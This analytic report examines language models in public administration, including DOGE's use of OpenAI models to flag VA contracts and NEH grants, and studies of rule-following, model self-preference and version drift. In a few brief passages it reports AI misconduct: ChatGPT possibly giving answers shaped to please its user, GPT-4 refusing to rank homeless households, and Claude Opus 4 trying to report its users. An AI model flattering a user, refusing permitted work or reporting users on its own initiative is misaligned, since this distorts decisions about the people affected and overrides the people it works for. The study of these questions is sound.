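A model can reach the right verdict without using the rule the agency gave it. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verdict Without the Rule*, using five openly available models and cases from 20 fields, including finance and education. They asked the models whether each case complied with a rule, then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another field, or changed "must" to "must not". Deleting the rule changed only about 5% of the verdicts, replacing it changed 8%, and reversing the obligation changed 7%.

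Four of the five models were right about 90% of the time when given the correct rule. In most cases they probably didn't need it, either because the facts made the answer clear or because they had learned the usual rule in training. Each of these four models had between 94 and 187 cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in those cases the models did follow the rule closely. The fifth model, a safety filter, answered "compliant" almost every time and did barely better than chance.

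High accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence that a model would apply an unusual local rule. Suppose most benefit schemes count savings when deciding who qualifies, but one council decides to ignore them. A test in which most applicants have no savings would rarely involve the council's rule. The council would learn more by testing the model on a few dozen invented applicants who qualify only because their savings are ignored.

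Other models complied more when the instruction was blunt. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) gave eight models decisions governed by clear rules and added emotional stories that should have made no difference. The stories' effect was tiny, about the same as approvals rising from 50% to 50.15%, though the study found possible exceptions in ambiguous cases and small deviations in emotional immigration cases, where a sympathetic story can have more influence. Seven of the eight models also complied when a single line told them to reverse the rule. Sadhu and colleagues may have seen less compliance because a reversed "must" inside a legal text could look like a misprint.

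When no rule decides a question, the answer can depend almost entirely on which model is used. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether someone should break a contract when doing so would be profitable even after paying damages. On identical facts, one model recommended a breach in 3.9% of cases and another in 100%. Telling models to "act as an attorney" made some more willing to recommend a breach and others less. Giving legal advice differs from deciding a claim, but a benefits office that told its model to "act as a caseworker" could find the effect just as hard to predict.

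Rewording a complaint can also change the outcome. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used 36 versions of each complaint, which differed in the education, age or social class that the writing suggested. The decision about money differed between two versions of the same complaint roughly 5% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 3% with another system, Jev. When the researchers reran identical texts, about 3% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions changed, so random inconsistency may explain a good part of its 5%.

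An average of 5% may also hide much larger effects. If a tenth of the complaints were so close that wording decided the outcome, with half of their versions succeeding, and wording never mattered in the rest, the average would still be about 5%. An agency that uses a loose criterion should expect more of these close cases.

### A taste for text written by models

Researchers have tested whether language models favour text written by models, a form of self-dealing comparable to an official favouring relatives. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2024) had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The final experiment used 109 products, 100 summaries of research papers and 250 film plots, with the same five models as writers and judges.

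*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from the published records. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time. People chose GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time, so the models were not simply picking the ones that people preferred.

He then checked whether each model favoured its own writing over other models'. For products, a model chose its own text 78.8% of the time and another model's text 77.5% of the time. After adjusting for some models writing more appealing text than others, the advantage across all three kinds of item was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more, so it rules out a strong preference but not a slight one.

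An earlier study by Tan and colleagues found an advantage of about 15 points, but its models were choosing between passages that answered a question. A model's own passage repeats the answer the model would have given anyway, so the model may have favoured the answer rather than the writing.

This leaning only superficially resembles self-interest, since the model gains nothing from the choice, but it could still hurt people. If two equally poor people applied to the hardship fund, one who used a chatbot to write her application might have a large advantage over one who wrote his own. The experiment doesn't show how large, because its models were choosing products and films by their descriptions rather than applying a test of need, and an application also includes evidence, such as payslips and rent arrears, that the writing cannot change.

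The order of the two texts also affected the choice. Depending on the model and the material, the first text was chosen between 11% and 92% of the time, and in a typical run the order decided about 40% of the items. If an office shuffles its files, a model's consistent leaning toward the first file becomes random inconsistency for applicants. Showing the model each pair in both orders would reveal the problem but would require twice as many requests.

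### When the vendor replaces the model

An agency may get different decisions from the same instruction after a new version of the model is introduced. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same set of about two dozen research papers. With one form of the instruction, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Two versions of Google's Gemini showed a similar gap, 92% versus 29%.

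The researchers then told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and to rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The choice of model version affected acceptance rates more than any change to the instructions or surrounding software. Those changes moved a single model's rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

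This is good evidence of stable leanings that an instruction may not correct, and it comes from models that were in use in 2026. But the sample was small, and the evidence doesn't show which version was the better reviewer. Judging research is a fair stand-in for the work of a grants office that assesses "merit", but less so for one that checks incomes.

A new version of a model can be more lenient or stricter than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied three upgrades of openly available models that scored proposals and computer code. Qwen became more lenient by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which would raise a pass rate from 50% to about 62%. Gemma became stricter, though much less so on real material than on items made up for the test. Mistral gave 93% of one pool the same score, and a fund with 100 applicants and 20 grants could not use scores like that to choose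 recipients.

If every score rose by the same amount, the hardship fund would still pay the same 20 people, while an office that approves everyone above a fixed score would approve more. But the study found that correcting for the overall shift removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual items changed, so an upgrade can also change who ranks highest.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found much the same in essay marking. It examined five changes of model version, and severity changed every time, in no consistent direction. Agreement, the study's measure of marking accuracy, clearly changed in four of the five. It rose when Claude Sonnet went from version 4 to 4.5, then fell with version 4.6.

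A vendor can also change a service without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model from keeping it but altering safety filters, default settings or the computers that run it. The evidence for unannounced changes is mixed. The paper cites one study that found large differences in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and another in which GPT-3.5's responses to tests of managerial bias stayed largely the same. In the complaints experiment, 97.2% of GPT-4o-mini's new decisions matched those of 19 October, and the researchers detected no change beyond ordinary variation.

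*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect that disappeared between May and June 2026 in a dated version of GPT-4o that was supposed to stay fixed. The researchers ran the same test eight times in each month and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model without saying so. But every June result was exactly zero, which a fault in the test might also produce. An agency could reduce this uncertainty by running a model on its own computers and keeping a copy, as the St. Louis researchers did for privacy, though it could then use only models that developers let it download.

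## Two American cases of a vague instruction given to a language model

President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut costs. Early that year, its staff gave OpenAI's models vague criteria and used the answers to help choose which federal contracts and grants to end. One programmer published his instructions and a lawsuit revealed another set, so outsiders can compare the instructions with the models' answers and what happened next.

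The staff were in a hurry because Trump had ordered agencies on 26 February 2025 to review their contracts and grants within 30 days, in consultation with DOGE. Agencies were to end some of these, where the law allowed, to save money or to advance his administration's policies.

### The contracts marked "munchable"

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it has about 76,000 contracts. DOGE sent the VA a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had founded a small e-commerce company but had no experience of government or health care. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, he started on 17 March 2025 and finished the first version of his program the next day, using AI to help write the code. The program sent the text of each contract to an OpenAI model, which applied the label "munchable", meant to identify contracts the VA could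 do without.

The model processed each contract twice. The first pass extracted details such as the contract's number and total value, and the second classified the contract as "munchable" or not. ProPublica analysed the instructions and found that two tests mattered most. One was whether the contract directly supported patient care, which appeared in nearly all of the model's explanations. The other was whether the VA's own staff could do the work, which the model gave as a reason in about a third of cases.

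"Directly" can mean several things. A hospital needs an internet connection to look after its patients, but the connection doesn't treat them. The model flagged several contracts for internet service on the grounds that they were too far removed from clinical care and that the VA could probably provide the service itself. Lavingia also didn't define "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" or DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked the model to consider whether prices were "reasonable" but gave it no other prices to compare them with.

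The program sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract. The first few pages of a contract mostly contain summary information, so in practice the program often tested whether those pages mentioned patient care.

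In one case the first pass recorded every field as "not found", but the model still called the contract munchable, citing a lack of evidence of essential medical work. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. McCubbins and colleagues described legislatures as deliberately assigning the burden of proof to steer agencies. Here, whenever information was missing, the burden was on showing that the contract should be kept, and it isn't clear that anyone had decided it should be.

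Some of the mistakes were factual errors that did not involve discretion. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A reviewer could prove those figures wrong from public spending databases, and Lavingia said VA staff later corrected them. The internet contracts are harder to classify, because the model's answer was foolish but fitted a narrow reading of its instructions.

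Lavingia's revisions to the instructions make it clearer what DOGE wanted. He told ProPublica that one set of clarifications probably followed a colleague's complaint that the program was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that the only clarifications about past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. If a programmer corrects only that kind of mistake, the program becomes harsher with each revision, even if nobody decides on a harsher policy.

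The model labelled more than 500 contracts "munchable" because its instructions listed their work as easy to bring in-house. But the VA had a hiring freeze and aimed to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. Lavingia accepted that outside companies might do some of this work better. Coglianese has argued that software can serve a legislature faithfully if it has a precise objective. He told ProPublica that these instructions seemed to be written on the assumption that contracts were "almost inherently wasteful", and he doubted that general-purpose language models were reliable enough for such a complex task.

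### Whether people checked the list

In his defence, Lavingia said he had only sorted the contracts for other people to review. He put the munchable ones at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees. He said that the VA ended no contract "without human review" and that he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The VA said that contracting experts, senior leaders and the staff responsible for each contract had reviewed the decisions. It also said it would not end a contract for work it couldn't do itself unless it had a contingency plan.

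This is a reasonable way to use an unreliable program, provided the reviewers have time and can disagree with its results. The program flagged just over 2,000 contracts. Twenty-five people could give each contract a two-hour review in four weeks, which an agency of the VA's size could manage.

Reviewers may not have had that much freedom. VA employees told ProPublica that when DOGE picked out contracts to cancel earlier in 2025, staff sometimes had only hours to defend one. An internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. But this was before Lavingia arrived, so it doesn't show how staff treated his list. Many employees also said they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

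ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analysing blood samples for a research project. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all. Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 and, ProPublica reported in June 2025, complained that the agency's lists were incomplete and full of errors. The VA replied that the cancellations would not harm veterans and would free billions of dollars for their care.

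These numbers don't show whether the program influenced the decisions. The VA ended about 0.8% of its 76,000 contracts, and at that rate it would have ended about 16 of the 2,000 on the list without using the list at all. Two dozen is only slightly more, but it is a minimum, and some of the 600 cancellations may have come before the program existed. To measure the program's effect, an auditor would need the full list of cancellations with their dates and the reviewers' notes.

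Lavingia made his own part unusually easy to inspect by publishing the code in late March, after asking Elon Musk, who then ran DOGE, for permission. Some VA contractors then wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts. Anyone who read the code could see that mentioning direct patient care in a contract's first 2,500 words might improve its chances of being kept without making it more useful to veterans. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he gave a magazine interview about his work.

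### How the humanities grants came before ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) has supported scholars, archives, museums and writers since 1965. Its chair chooses among applications after receiving advice from a council that includes 26 private citizens. The law that created the NEH sets broad purposes, which many different sets of grants would satisfy. However, the law is fairly specific about one purpose, which is to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including the cultures of minority, rural and tribal communities.

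In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI and environmental justice, as far as the law allowed, and to stop funding what he called gender ideology. NEH staff reviewed every grant awarded since January 2021 and rated its connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Judge Colleen McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, traces what happened to the list of rated grants after two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both men were in their twenties and had never worked on public grants or judged research in the humanities.

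Fox had already made his own list by searching grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" that listed 1,295 grants. McDonald later testified that the objective was to start again with "a clean slate".

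Fox then used ChatGPT. According to McMahon, he targeted the grants that the agency's own staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted each grant's short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and included a brief explanation. *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, a page by the American Historical Association, one of the groups that sued, puts the number of descriptions at 1,162. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh read none of the grant applications.

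The words "at all" made the test very easy to meet. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a plan to digitise African-American newspapers from California because the project would preserve "underrepresented voices". That is a plausible answer to Fox's question, so any mistake was in the question, which also covered the kind of work that Congress told the agency to support.

Other answers were wrong even on Fox's terms. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes, but its explanation mentioned only the industry's influence on officials and waste management. The answer was also about 180 characters long and contained the phrase "this description", which the full prompt prohibited. If that prompt produced the answer, ChatGPT failed to follow even simple formatting instructions.

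Submitting only the "not applicable" grants, rather than all of them, would also bias the result. Suppose staff rate 1,000 grants and find 300 that relate to DEI. If a second reviewer checks only the other 700 and wrongly says "Yes" to a tenth of them, she adds 70 grants to the list. She can't remove any that staff wrongly included among the first 300, because she doesn't review those.

### Who overrode whom

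Fox and Cavanaugh combined the staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers in spreadsheets that gave a "DEI Rationale" for each grant. They also stopped limiting themselves to DEI. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that they made clear they wanted to end any grants that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration".

On 31 March Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied on 1 April that DOGE should let a project continue if its entry made clear that it had no DEI component, but he acknowledged that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written some of the explanations. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that several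 made no sense.

DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. Between 1 and 3 April it emailed the notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version told recipients that the agency was moving its money to support the president's agenda, but didn't mention DEI or give ChatGPT's explanation.

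The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches, AI or DOGE's role. ChatGPT's part became known only because McMahon ordered the government to look again, and it then produced about 3,700 more.

### The ruling of 7 May 2026

The government argued that it had acted lawfully in carrying out the president's orders, ending grants connected with DEI and reducing discretionary spending. It also argued that McDonald, not DOGE, had made the decisions, and he testified that he was "the final decider". A new administration has some room to set priorities, and federal regulations allow an agency to end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, "to the extent authorized by law". McMahon also accepted that the law requires the council's advice before an award but not before every later action against a recipient.

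She nevertheless ruled against the government in a 143-page decision. Her first main finding was that DOGE had no authority to end the grants. Congress had given the agency's chair the power to make decisions about grants, and an executive order could not transfer it. The government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory. McMahon didn't believe that McDonald had made the decision, since he had written that it was DOGE's and could not explain why some grants survived.

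If McDonald had chosen the grants himself, that finding would probably not have applied. McMahon's second finding, that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, would still have counted against the government. The government may choose its message when it speaks for itself, but McMahon held that NEH grants pay for private people to express their own views, and that the government therefore may not withdraw a grant because it dislikes those views. She called the case "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". According to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she also held that targeting grants because they dated from the Biden years discriminated on the basis of political association.

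Third, she found that the government had denied people equal protection of the law. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes her as writing that DOGE "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics.

McMahon could reach these conclusions without deciding which projects deserved money, a question the agency's broad purposes leave open. A court can still rule on who may choose and forbid certain reasons for choosing. The weak criteria would therefore have protected DOGE more if it had had the authority to decide and had left no record of its reasons.

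The government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and therefore raised no constitutional problem. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the government (quoted in WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). She compared the argument to "The devil made me do it", a line by a character of the comedian Flip Wilson (The Spokesman-Review, *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*). If the argument had succeeded, officials would have had a reason to define their terms as loosely as possible, because leaving more to the model would have made them less responsible.

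McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the letters, but she didn't order it to pay the grants at once. The government had argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. McMahon replied that the plaintiffs were relying on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority. Her answer is open to argument, because two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had sent some disputes over cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims. Some plaintiffs conceded that these orders seemed to block their separate claim that the cancellations were arbitrary, and McMahon left that claim undecided.

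When the ruling came out, WTOP News reported that it was not clear whether the government would appeal. The Free Speech Center's account, dated 30 June, mentions no appeal by the government and says that the agency had begun restoring the grants. The plaintiffs had filed their own appeal before the ruling, in August 2025, after McMahon dismissed some of their claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal concerns closed offices and programmes, and American Council of Learned Societies' *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* (2026) gave its hearing date as 29 May 2026.

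### Whose preferences decided

One explanation is that the models drifted. ChatGPT's answer about plastics served no purpose that Fox is known to have had, nor did the VA model's decision to give up the internet. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to satisfy him. Models whose training rewards answers that people like might well behave this way, but she had no test to confirm it. A researcher could run the same descriptions again, first without the words "at all" in the prompt and then with a definition of DEI, and see how many answers changed.

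Even if ChatGPT leaned strongly towards "Yes", this may have made little difference to which grants were cut. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so at most about 40 of the 1,162 that Fox submitted can have survived because of a "No". Either ChatGPT answered "Yes" to nearly all of them, or a "No" usually did not protect a grant. The surviving grants look more like projects that someone chose for their subjects, such as the papers of presidents and of Einstein, than grants saved by ChatGPT's answers.

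A second explanation is that the models' output reflected the staff's own preferences. Fox had his keywords before he used ChatGPT, and Lavingia's team revised its instructions when the program flagged too little. This explanation fits the VA contracts best. DOGE wanted a long list, and the model filled in the details, some in ways that even Lavingia didn't defend. People at the VA then made the final decisions, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the program.

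A third explanation, that ChatGPT supplied reasons for a choice DOGE had largely made already, is more convincing for the humanities grants. Cavanaugh's list of "Biden Grants" existed on the first day. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight" why a grant might relate to DEI, which suggests he wasn't asking an open question. The acting chair then objected that some of the reasons were no good, and Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. However, a decision to end every grant would not have needed 1,162 separate questions, and some grants survived. Fox may have begun with an open mind about individual projects and lost interest in the distinctions between them as the deadline approached.

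The staff were probably acting on a presumed public interest, although, as with Robodebt, success may also have helped their careers. Their defenders could add that this view of the public interest came from an elected president's orders, but Congress had written a different one into the law. As McCubbins and colleagues would expect, whether the staff drifted depends on whether they were supposed to serve the president or Congress, and McMahon concluded that it was Congress.

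ChatGPT may still have affected the scale of the cancellations. One person spending five minutes on each of the 1,162 descriptions would have needed about 97 hours to read and explain them, most of the working time between the first meeting and the first notices. With ChatGPT, Fox could produce a written reason for every grant without reading the applications or asking anyone at the agency who had read them.

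## What restrains an official and is missing in a model

The NEH officials whom DOGE overruled had legal authority that ChatGPT lacked, and they also had careers, professional training and colleagues who would remember what they had done. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of such officials in *Economy and Society* (1922). In his account of bureaucracy, written rules give each office a fixed area of responsibility, higher offices supervise lower ones, and officials keep files. Officials have specialist training and work full time. A superior appoints them, they normally hold the post for life, and they can expect a salary, a pension and promotion. In return, they accept a duty to the office and treat everyone impersonally.

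A language model fits about half of this description. It can work from written rules in a fixed area, under supervision, with a complete file and little regard for who the applicant is. But it receives no salary and has no post to lose.

Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine. He thought an official who disagreed with an order should object but, if his superior insisted, carry it out as if he believed in it. But Weber also saw that officials' expertise gave them power over the politicians they served. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) credit him with recognising that a bureaucracy's partial independence is a structural feature of modern government. Their own account of what restrains American officials includes refusing orders and leaking to the press, which Weber's ideal official would not do.

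### A job to lose

A caseworker who favours her neighbours when awarding grants risks losing her salary and pension. The threat deters her even if her supervisor suspects nothing, because she knows what she is doing and can stop. Retraining a model can change its behaviour more directly than any threat, but it corrects only the faults that someone has found. Offering models outcomes they prefer, the nearest thing to a bonus, had no reliable effect in the experiment described earlier.

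The threat of dismissal also makes officials responsive to whoever can dismiss them. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), a rule issued by the US government's personnel office, traces how the power to dismiss has changed. An 1883 law required competitive examinations for many federal jobs but left managers largely free to fire people. From 1912 managers had to give written reasons, and from 1944 veterans could appeal. The 2026 rule removes these protections from posts that influence policy, so that agencies can quickly dismiss people for poor work, misconduct or "intentionally subverting Presidential directives". The change affects close to 8,000 workers, according to *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026).

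The courts have set some limits on the president's power to fire. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge* that US District Judge Jesse Furman ruled in October against firings that the government had justified by the president's constitutional powers alone. An official whom the president can fire at will has a stronger reason to follow the president's wishes than the statute when the two conflict.

An agency can remove a model by cancelling the contract, much as it can fire an official. This gives the vendor a reason to please the agency, but not necessarily to serve the law. Cancelling becomes harder once the people who used to do the work have left. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* makes this complaint about American agencies. Those agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, about half of them in operation or on trial.

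Officials who break the law may also face prosecution, perhaps under a later president. A model can't go to prison, and if the agency pays damages instead, the money comes from taxpayers. An agency could make a named official answer for each system. That would include thousands of decisions she had never seen, so this would be fair only if she could test the system and switch it off. O'Keefe and colleagues add that software acting online may not be identifiable as the government's, in which case nobody knows whom to prosecute.

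### Oaths, refusals and leaks

American federal employees swear to support the Constitution, not the president. Many also belong to a profession. A doctor who assesses disability claims can lose her licence if she falsifies a report, and her manager cannot rewrite the standards of medicine. The oath and the profession each give an official a standard to appeal to when a superior wants the wrong result, though it is hard to measure how often an oath changes a decision.

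A model's training also comes from outside the agency, but a company supplies it, and no professional body can strike the model off. Some legal scholars want to build legal limits into the systems. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, lists this as a possible remedy but admits that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. Even perfect legal limits would do little to constrain decisions about the hardship fund, because billions of different lists are lawful.

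US law protects employees who refuse to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues credit conscientious employees and officers with publicly exposing the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They expect developers to optimise government systems for obedience and secrecy unless the law requires otherwise, so officials may prefer to use software for their most controversial work.

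Models have not always been this obedient. GPT-4 at first refused to rank homeless households, and Claude Opus 4 tried to report its users. But a government can run an openly available model on its own computers, where the developer cannot withdraw it. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE used one such model, Meta's Llama 2, to sort federal employees' replies to an email inviting them to resign.

A person's refusal is better evidence than a model's that something is wrong. If five government lawyers resign over a policy, outsiders can infer that the matter was serious, because the lawyers gave up their salaries. A model loses nothing by refusing and may have misread a harmless request.

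O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could report wrongdoing to Congress automatically. Such a system would have no career to protect, but its false reports could make the real ones hard to find. If it handled a million decisions a year and wrongly reported one in a thousand, Congress would receive 1,000 false reports a year. Someone outside the agency would also have to control the reporting, since the agency could otherwise switch it off to hide wrongdoing.

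### Five hundred officials and one model

Differences between officials are unfair to people whose cases go to a harsh one, as in the Miami asylum court, but they also limit how far an agency as a whole can drift. Suppose 500 officials receive cases at random, and each leans for or against families. On the line used earlier, where the legislature wants 0, their biases average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared loss in each case is 0.5², or 0.25, but the biases cancel over the whole caseload.

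If one model with a bias of 0.3 in favour of families replaces the officials, the squared loss falls to 0.09. If the officials' biases followed a bell curve, about 55% of applicants would have met an official who was more biased, in either direction, than the model. But the model favours families in every case, and a pensioner whom it refuses cannot hope to get a different official by reapplying.

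| Who decides | Expected squared loss per case | Overall tilt |
|---|---|---|
| One of 500 varied officials | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three of those officials, averaging their views | 0.08 | 0 |
| One model with a bias of 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| One of 500 officials hired for similar views | 0.25 | 0.3 |

A panel of three officials does slightly better than the model in each case and has no overall bias, but it takes three times as much labour. Three copies of the model would be no better than one.

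The last row supposes that selective hiring has moved the officials' average to 0.3 and narrowed their spread to 0.4. Their decisions are then still inconsistent, but also lean in one direction as the model's do. Selective hiring is a practical concern. Anews' *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (2026) reports that more than 70,000 federal job postings had asked applicants how they would help advance the president's policies. The personnel office called the question optional. A judge blocked it in September, finding that it probably infringed free speech.

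In principle the model's bias is easier to correct, because an agency that measured it at 0.3 could subtract 0.3 from every score. But under a criterion like "greatest need", there is no agreed correct score to measure the bias against. When two officials disagree about a file, their supervisor can see that the criterion is unclear, whereas a single consistent model produces no such disagreement.

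An agency might try to restore variety by using several models, but this works only if they make different mistakes. If three models each had a typical bias of 0.3 and their biases were unrelated, averaging their answers would cut the expected squared loss from 0.09 to 0.03. If the biases had a correlation of 0.8, the loss would fall only to 0.078.

Some evidence suggests correlations that high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The measure overstates the problem because it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity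 Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites separate findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. It warns that counting suppliers may overstate how much variety a system has.

Copies of the same model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%).

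*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work on why this matters beyond one office. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can suit each decision-maker who adopts it and still leave society worse off than independent, less reliable judges would. Later researchers measured how often systems built from the same components exclude the same people. However, equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. An agency could therefore run several models on old files, keep those whose mistakes differ most, and assign new cases among them at random. That would reproduce some of the variety of the 500 officials and some of their unfairness.

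### Hearings, memory and delay

A hearing limits drift because the applicant can supply facts that the form doesn't ask for, and because the official has to face someone the decision will hurt. Software could be better than an official at gathering those facts. A caseworker with 21 minutes per file can't interview everyone, while a chatbot could question all 100 applicants to the hardship fund in one evening. But the answers matter only if they can change the result, and South Africa's grant appeals allowed no new evidence.

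The discomfort of refusing someone in person is harder to replace. In the experiments with emotional stories, pleas hardly changed the models' decisions when a clear rule applied. That is an advantage when sympathy would lead an official away from the rule, but a disadvantage when the rule is harsher than intended.

Long-serving staff remember things that were never written down in the files Weber described. Someone who was there when the council created the hardship fund may remember that the council was worried about heating bills. This helps when each new manager changes the working rule a little and nobody else knows what it was originally. A model has no record of past cases unless the agency supplies one, and the vendor may replace the model next year. The agency could attach the council's minutes and past decisions to every request. That might preserve more than a retiring caseworker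 passes on, but it would also preserve any bad habits in the old decisions.

The slowness of human officials gives other institutions time to intervene. Suppose a court needs six weeks to decide whether to suspend an unlawful policy. Fifty caseworkers who each complete 17 files a week would make 5,100 decisions before the court ruled, while software could make 100,000 in a night. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people would then have to seek a remedy after the harm, which is harder to obtain, especially against the federal government. An agency could try each new instruction on a few hundred files and wait before applying it more widely, but people who need money would have to wait longer for it.

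Staff shortages can also make the law less harsh in practice. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties knowing that prosecutors would concentrate on serious cases. Suppose a minor offence carries a $2,000 fine and officials catch one offender in fifty, so the expected penalty is $40. Software that caught everyone would raise it to $2,000. It would apply every rule correctly and still punish offenders far more than Congress intended.

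### An obedient staff

Rozenshtein thinks that practical limits have restrained American presidents more than constitutional limits have. The president is one person in charge of nearly 3 million employees, who can delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the White House saying "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened.

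According to the theory of the "unitary executive", the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. Rozenshtein argues that AI could make this control practical for the first time. A government could train a model, which he calls a "cognitive proxy", on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether every memo and recommendation agrees with the president's views. Even the most diligent presidents have had time for only 20 or 30 issues, but a model could produce a "presidential" view on wetlands permits or organic labels. The proxy would bypass professional independence and expert dissent, which Rozenshtein sees as possible safeguards against tyranny.

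A proxy would also carry its developer's leanings into decisions on which the president had no view. Rozenshtein suggests keeping it accurate by checking a few decisions with the president. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions a month, 2,000 of them contrary to the president's wishes, and the president checks 50. There is a 36% chance that those 50 include none of the 2,000. Presidents might therefore get less control than Rozenshtein fears, but the control they lose would go to the model's designers instead of to independent officials.

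Defenders of presidential control reply that officials' resistance is itself unaccountable. OPM writes that a president must be able to carry out an agenda that voters endorsed, "free from antidemocratic, unaccountable bureaucratic resistance". The Supreme Court has stressed that the president is elected by the entire nation. Rozenshtein rejects this argument but accepts that, by its logic, a proxy would be the height of democratic accountability.

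E&E News' *Trump team* reports that OPM supports the rule with a study that found career staff at the Environmental Protection Agency moved policy in the opposite direction from President Reagan's goals. But Reagan's first head of the agency clashed with Congress, which cited her for contempt for withholding documents about toxic waste. Staff who resisted her may have drifted from the president's purpose while staying close to Congress's.

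Quiet resistance by officials is harder to defend than open refusal. When an official deliberately loses a file or delays a memo, she gives no reason that anyone can review. If she refuses in writing, she can still be wrong, but a superior, a court or a newspaper can judge what she did. Developers could in principle build a model that refuses openly and never stalls, but someone would still have to decide which instructions it should refuse. If that person works for the president, the restraint depends on the president's own lawyers.

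### What a reviewer can do with a model

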